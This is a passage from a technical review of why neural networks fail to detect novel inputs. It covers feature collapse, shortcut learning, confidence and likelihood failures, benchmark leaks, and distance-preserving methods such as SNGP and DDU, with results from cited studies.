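Yang and colleagues call the collapse "inevitable", but that holds only under their assumptions. The independence assumption is the first to fail in practice. In photographs of butterflies, colour helps to identify the species and would also help to tell a butterfly from an X-ray, so training encourages a network to keep it. The single-domain assumption excludes varied collections such as ImageNet, which they say have almost no domain features to lose. The theorem also requires full compression, but ordinary training minimises prediction error rather than L. They accept that a network with many spare weights and little regularisation (pressure towards simplicity) may never reach the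 minimal representation.

The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the training distribution, because its mutual information is an average over that distribution. In the example with a and b, suppose a network computes z = a + 5·max(0, b − 2). In training, b never exceeds 2, so z always equals a, and I(b; z) is zero. By the theorem's standard, the network has discarded b completely. But given the input (1, 9), it computes z = 36, which any novelty score would flag. The theorem therefore shows that training does nothing to make a network react to a new domain, but the network may react anyway.

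#### When compression is only partial

To deal with partial compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for anyone who guesses one quantity from limited information about it. Suppose half the images come from the training domain and half from another, and a detector has to guess the domain d from z. Its error rate p must satisfy

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≥ 1 − I(d; z).

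Even partial collapse can make a detector unreliable. If z carries no information about the domain, the detector can only guess and is wrong half the time. With 0.1 bits of information, it is wrong at least 32% of the time, and with 0.5 bits, at least 11%.

The inequality guarantees many errors when there is little information, but a poor novelty score can also cause many errors. In one of the paper's results, for a network trained on colon tissue, a novelty score called ReAct missed 61% of images from other domains at the usual threshold, while Mahalanobis distance missed 12.5% with the same network.

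Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure I(x_d; z) directly. Across ten datasets, a score based on the nearest training examples reached an average AUROC of about 0.91 on other domains with two types of network. This is far above chance but well below the 0.996 that the same kind of score reached with features from a general-purpose network. The experiments fit a partial loss of domain information and are evidence against the total loss that the theorem describes.

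### Keeping a difference without using it

A proof about decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, seems to rule out collapse altogether. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely have different representations at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one.

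The proof treats the squared distance between the two representations as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth in a strong sense, which means it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different representations. They then show that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't flatten a solid region of possible weights into such a thin set, so training doesn't make the two representations identical either. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same representation. With access to the internal states at every position, they could reconstruct the original text exactly.

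*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from internal states to the model's output probabilities. It also notes that the mathematics assumes real numbers, whereas computers round them. Still, the result contradicts the premise in *Domain Feature Collapse* that real networks always compress their input to some degree, because a transformer that gives every prompt its own representation loses no information in theory.

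But a difference between two representations may have no effect. Suppose training leaves a tiny weight on b, so that z = 1·a + 0.001·b. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 9) now give 1 and 1.009. Someone who knew a and the exact value of z could work out b, but a novelty score would miss the change in b, because a shift of 0.009 is tiny when z varies between about −2 and 2 among ordinary inputs.

Something similar happens in real transformers. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that certain different sequences can have last-token representations that are arbitrarily close together. The model then can't respond to them differently, so it makes errors in tasks such as counting and copying. The two proofs are compatible because a distance can be greater than zero but too small to survive rounding. So for language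 models, the useful question is whether a difference is large enough, and in the right form, to change what the model does.

### Neural collapse, excessive invariance and shortcut learning

Researchers use several other terms for networks that ignore differences, including neural collapse, which sounds like feature collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and continued after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. The features of images in the same category converged on a single point, and the points for different categories moved as far apart as possible. With three categories, the points end up 120 degrees apart as seen from the centre. According to *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), this arrangement is provably optimal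 for standard supervised objectives.

Neural collapse, in which familiar inputs with the same label converge, differs from feature collapse, in which a new input lands among familiar ones. Neural collapse can even help prevent feature collapse, because tight clusters leave more empty space in which a new input can stand out. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of an image network. Layers with stronger neural collapse were better at detecting new categories (a correlation of 0.77), but their features were less useful for learning to classify new categories (−0.60). This tradeoff matters for an agent that has to learn about what it has detected. Harun and colleagues use "feature collapse" differently, to mean convergence within a category.

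Neural collapse in its pure form also occurs only under certain conditions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists several, including that the number of categories is at most one more than the number of features. Language models usually don't meet this condition, because each possible next token counts as a category and there are tens of thousands of them.

Excessive invariance means that a network's output stays the same when a change in the input should have altered it. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards, from its final numbers to an image. The network classifies with 1,000 of these numbers, one for each ImageNet category, and doesn't use the rest. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The picture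 it produced looked like the second image, but the network gave it the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. An approximate version of this method worked on a standard network that can't run backwards.

These pictures were made to fool the classifier, often by changing what distinguishes one known category from another, so they didn't have to contain anything new. The network could reconstruct the whole picture, so it hadn't lost any information, but the classifier didn't use the numbers that encoded the difference. Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that is relevant to it.

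Networks can learn shortcuts, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as rules that work on test data from the same source as the training data but fail elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes could appear in any corner, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller.

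The invented classifier that mistakes a white dog for a cat also uses a shortcut. Shortcuts and feature collapse often occur together, because a network that can rely on position doesn't have to represent shape. But a network can represent shape and still base its answer on position, in which case the error comes from its rule rather than its representation. Shortcuts can also make familiar things unrecognisable. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach because most cows in their training pictures stood on grass.

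### Ignoring differences is also how a network generalizes

A network shouldn't keep every difference between its inputs. A network that recognises cats has to give the same answer wherever the cat is in the picture, so it has to ignore position at some stage. Suppose an input has ten yes/no features that don't affect the right answer. They can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A network that treats each combination as a separate case would need examples of all 1,024, but a network that ignores all ten features can apply what it learns from one example to every combination.

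Postels and colleagues consider the ability to ignore irrelevant features a strength of networks trained to classify, even though it can make new inputs indistinguishable from old ones. They also argue that a network's uncertainty should be high only for new inputs on which it performs worse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that collapsing different inputs together can improve accuracy, and that forcing a network to respond to every change can make classification harder.

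In their work on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues point out that networks do generalize beyond their training data, sometimes very far, but in ways nobody intended. For example, a network may identify an abstract pattern as a guitar with high certainty. Similarly, feature collapse is harmful when it removes a difference that changes which action is right.

The training data may not show which differences between inputs matter. In an example with two inputs, van Amersfoort and colleagues suppose that both are medical measurements and only the first predicts the diagnosis. A doctor would still want to know if the second were wildly abnormal. But if the second number is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it, however extreme it is. The training data and the trained networks could be identical in both cases, so only someone who knows what the second number measures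 can tell whether ignoring it is a mistake.

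## Can the agent's confidence, or a novelty detector, reveal what its representation has dropped?

No novelty score can recover a difference that a network's features have lost completely. But the loss is usually partial, so engineers often compute a score from what remains without changing the trained network. The network's confidence often doesn't reflect these traces of novelty.

### High confidence far from the training data

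Suppose a classifier assigns scores, known as logits, of 8, 1 and 0 to three categories. Softmax converts these into a confidence of e⁸/(e⁸ + e¹ + e⁰), or 99.9%, in the first category, whatever the input is. Only the gaps between the logits matter, so logits of 3, −4 and −5 also produce 99.9%. The evidence for the first category is much weaker in the second case, but the confidence doesn't change because the evidence for the other two is weaker by the same amount.

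Confidence can even rise as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless the top two logits change at the same rate, the gap between them widens without limit and the confidence approaches 100%.

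For example, suppose the top two logits are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. At α = 5 they are equal, and the confidence is 50%. At α = 30 they are 10 and 5, and the confidence is 99.3%. At α = 55 it is above 99.99%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes the confidence approach 100% more slowly. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no region has two categories whose logits depend on the input in the same way. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which the influence of each training example fades with distance. Far from the data, those networks give every category nearly the same probability.

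The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so α can't grow forever. The inputs it does cover are also fairly easy to catch with a score based on distance. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so the gap between logits can grow without limit only if the features do too, and the score would flag features that extreme. A new input with ordinary features is harder to catch, because distance and confidence can both miss it.

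### Missing familiar features

One simple novelty score is the largest logit before softmax, with a low value taken as a sign of novelty. This "max logit" score does distinguish logits of 8, 1 and 0 from logits of 3, −4 and −5. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed an explanation for why it works in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. Many of a network's features respond to patterns, such as fur or a wheel, and a category's logit adds up the patterns that count towards it. A new object contains fewer of these patterns, so its largest logit is lower. According to their hypothesis, the score responds mainly to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to the presence of new ones.

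To test this, they trained a classifier on eight categories of photographs, including birds, boats and dogs, and showed it objects from seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. They first had to find out which features respond to the object and which to the background. So they blurred the object in familiar pictures and recorded which features became weaker or stronger. Each feature also counts either for or against a given category, which makes four groups. For each of 857 pictures of new objects, they then calculated how much each group had lowered the largest logit, compared with an average familiar picture. The picture with the highest novelty score gave these results:

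| When the object is blurred, the feature becomes | The feature counts | Drop in the largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | For the category | 6.232 |
| Stronger | Against the category | 1.114 |
| Weaker | Against the category | 0.130 |
| Stronger | For the category | 0.050 |

Nearly all of the 0.130 drop came from the absence of features that normally support the category. The drop would have been much larger if the network had detected something foreign in the picture and counted it against the category. The supporting features also accounted for almost all the variation across the 857 pictures. In the pictures with the lowest novelty scores, these features were even stronger than in the average familiar picture, so those new objects looked more like a known category to the network than known objects usually do.

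Dietterich and Guyer sorted the features into the four groups by their response to familiar pictures. A feature that responded only to new objects would not have fallen into any group, so the experiment could not have detected it. Training does little to encourage such features, however.

They also derived predictions from the hypothesis. The max logit score should do better than Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't depend on whether a feature matters to a category. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with six categories treated as familiar and four as new, max logit reached an AUROC of 0.883 and Mahalanobis distance 0.597. Hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms, and blurring the familiar objects did lower the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. Training on more categories should produce more informative features. When they added 80 categories to the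 ten the classifier needed, its AUROC on ten further categories rose from 0.757 to 0.886.

A score that depends on missing features works poorly when a picture contains both a familiar object and a new one. The familiar object supplies the expected features, so the largest logit stays high and the new object goes unnoticed. For example, a car's camera might show an ordinary truck next to something the car's designers never thought of. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, but this requires the system to recognise the new thing as an object.

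They compare these networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper, who raised some kittens surrounded only by vertical lines and others surrounded only by horizontal ones. When an experimenter shook a rod held vertically, the cat raised with vertical lines ran to play with it and the other ignored it. When the rod was held horizontally, the cat raised with horizontal lines ran to play with it and the other ignored it.

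### New categories that resemble known ones

If a new thing has features that the agent's representation leaves out, those features can't trigger a warning. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, call this the "familiarity trap", in which a network mistakes a new category for a similar known one with high confidence. Their example is an app that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and encounters a dangerous species that resembles a safe one.

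They measured the effect with photographs of plants, animals and fungi from the nature website iNaturalist. They trained one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then tested both on other species, grouped by the number of steps up the biological family tree to the nearest ancestor shared with a training species. A species one step away belongs to the same genus as a training species, and a species seven steps away is a plant or a fungus.

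Detection was hardest at one step, where the max logit score had an AUROC of only 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. It generally improved with distance, but dropped again at seven steps. Lang and colleagues suggest this drop occurred because the networks had learned some features of plants, which often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs. If so, an object can score as familiar even when the network has no category for it.

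How closely two species are related only approximates how similar they look, and neither measures how much harm it does to confuse them. Mistaking one warbler for another seldom hurts anyone, but a mushroom that is safe to eat can belong to the same genus as a poisonous one.

### How much of the loss lies in the features?

Li and colleagues, whose network placed dogs among cats (AUROC 0.537), argue that such failures reflect a basic defect in the usual detectors. Feature-based scores measure distance from the training examples, and logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known category to choose, but neither measures the probability that the input comes from outside the training distribution.

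They used their linear classifier, trained on labelled familiar and new inputs, as an "oracle" to sort the errors of feature-based scores by cause. Errors that the oracle also makes come from indistinguishable features, and errors that disappear when Mahalanobis distance uses only the most informative directions come from irrelevant features. In the two vision transformers (a widely used type of image model) they tested on ImageNet, irrelevant features accounted for almost the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

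Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, had already used a more flexible oracle, made of 1,000 decision trees. Garrepalli also trained a second network on all the categories, including those treated as new, to see how much a better representation would help.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10 (6 known categories, 4 new) | CIFAR-100 (80 known, 20 new) |
|---|---|---|
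| Max logit score | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle, using the same network's features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle, using features of a network trained on all categories | 0.987 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, an ideal score would have gained 0.129 and an ideal representation another 0.082. On CIFAR-100, the gains would have been 0.072 and 0.020. In both cases, the network had kept more information about the new categories than the score used. However, Garrepalli's oracle was trained on examples of those categories, so its results show what the features contain, not what a detector could achieve without examples. On CIFAR-100, much of the shortfall remained even after training on every category, so the network's lack of exposure to the new categories can't explain all of it.

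#### When uncertainty points the wrong way

Logit-based scores make errors even when the features are good, because some familiar inputs are ambiguous. An ImageNet photograph may show objects from several categories, leaving the network rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to distinguish such photographs from images of new categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

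New inputs can also produce very little uncertainty. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, got about the same confidence as ordinary ImageNet pictures. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified clear pictures of dogs as trucks, as confidently as it did real trucks. Across 14 image networks and three collections of new images, softmax confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the new ones (the FPR@95).

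The researchers also found high error rates in text. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, its scores classed about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions as familiar. Those pairs pose the question the model was trained to answer, so many of its answers may still have been right and a warning might have been unnecessary. The scores also classed 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering task as familiar, which is more worrying because the task had changed.

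#### Ensembles, outliers and larger networks

Engineers can train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so adding more familiar data makes the networks agree more even though new objects are just as new as before. In their demonstration, a statistical approximation of an ensemble that varied only a network's last layer became worse at detecting new images as the amount of familiar data grew.

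This argument assumes that enough data would determine all of a network's weights. A flexible network may have many possible weight settings that agree on every familiar input but disagree on others, in which case an ensemble could still be useful. But if the ensemble's members differ only in their last layer, they all share the same features. Dietterich and Guyer expect substantial gains only from ensembles whose members have different representations.

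Lang and colleagues trained five whole networks separately for each ensemble. In detecting new birds from the same genus as familiar ones, disagreement among the networks had an AUROC of 0.670, compared with 0.701 for the ensemble's max logit score. Disagreement did better only for the most distant species. Separately trained networks can all mistake the same new bird for a familiar one, because they learn from the same pictures and labels.

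Another remedy, outlier exposure, adds pictures from outside the known categories to the training data and trains the network to assign every known category equal probability on them. When Li and colleagues tried it with CIFAR-10, detection improved for most collections of new categories but not for handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently collected pictures of the known categories.

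Adding a category called "other" has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups. It did poorly with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

Larger networks with more varied training help. On a difficult set of new categories, softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 77% with ResNet-50, a standard network, and 56% with the largest network in the comparison, which was pretrained on internet images. Even for that network, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, and the best available score was well below the oracle. Scores that combined features and logits were not consistently better than scores that used only one of them.

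Li and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that the scores can't guarantee detection, and that their success depends on which new inputs arrive, better than it supports their broader claim that the whole approach is misspecified, meaning that it solves a different problem from the one intended. A detector that catches 44% of difficult new images is still of some use to an agent that would otherwise catch none, as long as its designers don't treat the absence of a warning as proof that a situation is familiar.

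### Would it help to train without labels?

Training a network to predict labels rewards it for ignoring everything that doesn't help with the prediction, so training without labels may help. Self-supervised methods train a network on a task made from the pictures alone, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph or working out how far a photograph has been rotated. A novelty score then uses the resulting features.

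Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that this only changes which differences the network ignores. They divide an input x into two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The substitute task y₁ depends only on x₁, while the categories that people care about depend only on x₂. If z is a representation that keeps everything needed for the task and as little else as possible, then

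I(x₂; z) = 0.

The representation contains no information about x₂, so it can't separate known categories from new ones. Choosing different categories for the training set makes no difference, because the choice concerns x₂, which is irrelevant to the task. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness. For instance, a network that learns to detect how far a face has been rotated may not need to represent whether the face is happy or angry.

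The reasoning resembles that of the theorem in *Domain Feature Collapse* and has similar limits. The theorem therefore identifies a risk, and experiments are needed to show how often it occurs.

Yang and colleagues designed a test in which familiar and new pictures are as alike as possible. They took collections of pictures showing seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food, and held out a random quarter of the categories in each as new. The same kind of face could appear in both the familiar and new groups with a different expression. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary classifier's confidence and the best result for each method that used no category labels.

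| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier trained with labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Matching altered copies of a picture | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Predicting rotation | 0.466 | 0.511 | 0.507 |
| Filling in missing parts of a picture | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, pretrained on pictures with captions | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

Most results without labels are close to chance. CLIPN did well on cars and food, but Yang and colleagues point out that its pretraining captions often named makes of car and kinds of food. Those captions were in effect labels, so the "new" cars may not have been new to CLIPN. Captions containing "angry" helped less with faces, because some described pictures of other things, such as a clenched fist.

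Using labels did not solve the problem either. The ordinary classifier did best on faces, but at the usual threshold it still accepted 88% of the new expressions as familiar. The figures were 89% on cars and 81% on food.

Training without labels can still work when the substitute task happens to require the right features, or when new inputs differ from familiar ones in many ways. Yang and colleagues also mention cases in which failing to recognize something new does no harm. For example, a medical system that only has to detect that a patient has some disease can mistake a new disease for a known one and still be right. But it must distinguish the two if they require different treatments, and patient records collected today can't include a disease that appears next year.

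### Why a new picture can be more probable than a familiar one

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, that generative models can assign higher probability density to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. These models seem to offer a more direct way to detect novelty because they learn a density p(x) for the pictures themselves, which should be low for unfamiliar pictures. The researchers trained the generative model Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density.

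| Pictures shown to the model trained on CIFAR-10 | Average bits per value |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, not used in training | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |

Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore gave a typical picture of a house number a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new picture of an animal or vehicle. Two other kinds of generative model also gave house numbers higher densities. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher densities to animals and vehicles.

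One cause is that pictures of house numbers are simpler. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images always received the highest likelihoods and complex ones tended to receive the lowest. After correcting the likelihood for complexity, the same models could detect out-of-distribution images as well as or better than the best methods of the time.

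High density also doesn't mean that a value is typical. If 3,072 independent numbers are each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the densest point is where all the numbers are zero. But a random draw almost always lies about √3072, or 55, from that point, because there are vastly more possible combinations at that distance. A picture at the densest point would therefore be highly unusual. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that addresses this by flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. The test succeeded in several of the cases where simply using density had failed.

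Li and colleagues reply that whether a point is typical depends on what one measures. The point with all zeros is extremely unusual in its distance from the centre, but the average of its numbers is zero, which is what one would expect of a random draw. Someone has to decide which properties count, as with Watanabe's ducklings.

Their more general objection comes from Bayes' rule, by which the odds that an input is new are

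P(new | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | new) / p(x | familiar)] × [P(new) / P(familiar)].

A generative model trained on familiar pictures estimates only p(x | familiar). The odds that a picture is new also depend on how likely it would be if it were new, and familiar pictures contain no information about that. Without this second probability, even an accurate model can be a poor detector. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show dogs from 1,000 equally common breeds, and half show cats from ten equally common breeds. A model that captures the breeds gives each dog breed a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. By probability alone, each dog seems 100 times as unusual as each cat, though both are familiar, and this difference doesn't help detect a new animal such as a horse.

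More capable generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer (a model that generates images by removing noise) trained on ImageNet. Its training loss worked reasonably well as a novelty score for photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on textures. The model could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. A model can thus reproduce a novel input well because the input is made of patterns that the model already handles well.

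### What good benchmark results show

Novelty detectors work in many tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, reports an AUROC of 0.999 for Mahalanobis distance when a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect house numbers. A language model trained on film reviews separated them from three other collections of text with AUROCs of about 0.90 to 0.94. Such results are evidence that training does not always erase the signs of novelty. An ordinary detector would often be enough if an agent only had to notice inputs this different from its training data.

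But most such tests take the familiar and new inputs from separate collections, which usually differ in many ways besides their categories. A detector can succeed by responding to any of these differences. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the method that matches altered copies of a picture did well on such tests but little better than chance on faces. So a high score with separate collections doesn't mean that a detector would flag a new expression, a new car or a new disease among otherwise familiar cases.

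Pretraining can make novelty detection look better than it is. Li and colleagues compared 54 image networks and found a sharp jump in detection for some of the best. Those networks had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which was also the source of the "new" categories. Lang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch to avoid this problem, because ImageNet has 269 categories of wild animals that might overlap with the species in their test.

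Other faults make detectors look worse than they are. Balachandran cites 2023 work by Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues that found familiar objects in some widely used collections of "new" images, in some cases in more than half of the images. Tests that use these collections mark a detector wrong when it correctly accepts such an image as familiar.

Balachandran discovered a more extreme version by accident. In a test with scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as the new category, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector's examples of familiar documents still included them. The detector therefore rated memos as familiar, which the test counted as an error. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

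When this kind of leak occurs, a classifier trained with labels separates the supposedly new category almost perfectly, because the network has learned it, while detectors trained only on familiar examples do badly. Balachandran built a test for this pattern. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 standard pairings of familiar and new images, in which the new categories look similar to the familiar ones. Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the task, not to a leak.

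The audit rules out one explanation for poor results on the standard pairings. Pretraining could still have contributed to the good results, which would be a separate fault. The leak that Balachandran found lowers scores, so we can't infer from its absence whether high scores reflect the kind of novelty an agent needs to notice.

In 19 settings without the leak, classifiers trained with labels had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. The best detector without labels scored only 0.001 lower for house numbers, but 0.02 to 0.10 lower in most of the tests with more similar inputs. Balachandran had earlier reported that this gap widens as new inputs get closer to familiar ones, but withdrew the claim because the measure of closeness was itself a detector's score. With an independent measure, the correlation almost vanished. Lang and colleagues avoided this flaw by measuring closeness by the biological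 family tree, but their finding is about how well detectors perform, not how far they lag behind a classifier with labels.

The gap between detection with and without labels was largest for newsgroup posts. Balachandran trained a language model on posts with one topic, Macintosh hardware, left out. A classifier trained with labels on the model's features could pick out posts on the missing topic with an AUROC of 0.91, while the best detector without labels reached only 0.57. The features had kept most of what distinguished these posts, but the classifier needed labelled posts about Macintosh hardware, and an agent has no such examples when a topic first appears.

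## Can a network be made to keep the differences that matter?

A novelty score can use only the differences between inputs that a network's features preserve, so several research groups have tried to change which differences training preserves. The best-known approach constrains the distances between features to reflect the distances between inputs, so the network can't discard a difference merely because the training labels don't depend on it.

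### Features that preserve distance

Let d be a measure of distance. For two images, it is usually the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values. A representation φ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive numbers K_L and K_U such that, for every pair of inputs,

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(φ(x₁), φ(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂).

The left side prevents feature collapse. The network that computed z = 1·a + 0·b gave the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 9) the same feature, but these inputs are 9 apart, so the inequality would require their features to be at least 9K_L apart. The right side prevents small changes in the input from changing the features a lot. Without it, a network could keep all inputs apart by scattering nearly identical pictures across the representation, and what it learned from one picture would not carry over to others like it.

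Most implementations rely on residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output. Such a block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g is the part that training adjusts. Suppose g never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor c, and c is below 1. At worst, g cancels a fraction c of the difference between the inputs, and the rest survives:

(1 − c) · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ (1 + c) · d(x₁, x₂).

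Spectral normalization keeps c small. The spectral norm of a layer's weights is the largest factor by which they can stretch a difference between inputs, and the method rescales the weights to keep this factor below a chosen limit. If c is 0.5, each block changes the distance between two inputs to between 50% and 150% of its previous value. These bounds multiply from block to block, so after ten blocks the distance could be as little as 0.1% of the original or almost 58 times the original. Different inputs still get different representations, but a difference that has shrunk to a thousandth of its size may be too small to noticeably affect a novelty score.

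A penalty on the network's gradients can also enforce the inequality, but according to van Amersfoort and colleagues it is slower and less stable. They say fully reversible networks can guarantee the inequality but need considerably more memory.

#### SNGP, DUE and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It uses distance-preserving layers and replaces the usual last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. A later version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), reports better novelty detection with no loss of accuracy on familiar inputs. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*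 (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one network, although a single network can't show how much different solutions to the same task would disagree.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a weakness in SNGP's approximation when they trained SNGP on points with a gap in the middle. With 1,000 points it was very uncertain in the gap, but with a million it was almost as certain there as elsewhere, even though the gap was still empty. Their method, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), summarises the training data with a small number of representative points and stays uncertain in the gap. DUE also applies spectral normalization to the batch normalization layers, which SNGP does not do. These layers rescale features, and in trained networks they could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

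With the constraint, the two deep kernel models that had scored AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876 on house numbers both reached about 0.96. But the constrained models used a Wide ResNet, while the unconstrained ones used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections. Distance preservation therefore may not explain all of the improvement.

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU). They trained an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each category. An input counts as new if its features fall in a region of low density. They used the softmax output separately, to detect ambiguity. For example, a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 may have familiar features, and more training data won't settle which digit it is.

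The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain images of everyday objects, so they are harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10 than images of house numbers are.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax uncertainty, ordinary network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
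| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU roughly matched an ensemble with a fraction of the computation, but it beat an ordinary network by only two to four percentage points. SNGP's advantage was smaller or absent. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, SNGP was worse than softmax uncertainty at separating Tiny ImageNet from the training data (0.789 against 0.815).

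### Does the constraint cause the gains?

The inequality can't hold in most networks that use it. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function that reduces the number of dimensions is bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and DUE's network reduces them to 640 features.

They also describe how to find pairs of images that collapse, by starting from any image and changing it in tiny steps, each in a direction to which the network doesn't respond at that point. A step of length ε changes the features by only about ε², up to a constant factor. So 1,000 steps of 0.01 can move the image by up to 10 and the features by about 0.1, while 100,000 steps of 0.0001 can move the image just as far and the features by only about 0.001. Engineers also often let c exceed 1 because it works better in practice, but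 this removes the guarantee even for a single block.

Mukhoti and colleagues cite this analysis as support for the view that spectral normalization makes features bi-Lipschitz, but its first theorem rules that out for any network that shrinks its input. Image networks shrink a picture by dropping values at regular intervals, which destroys fine detail but leaves broad shapes. Smith and colleagues proved a weaker property, that a residual block with c below 1 preserves distances between blurred versions of two images if the images differ mainly in their broad shapes. They could not prove that this condition continues to hold from layer to layer. If their explanation is right, the constraint should help more with a large unfamiliar object than with a hairline crack.

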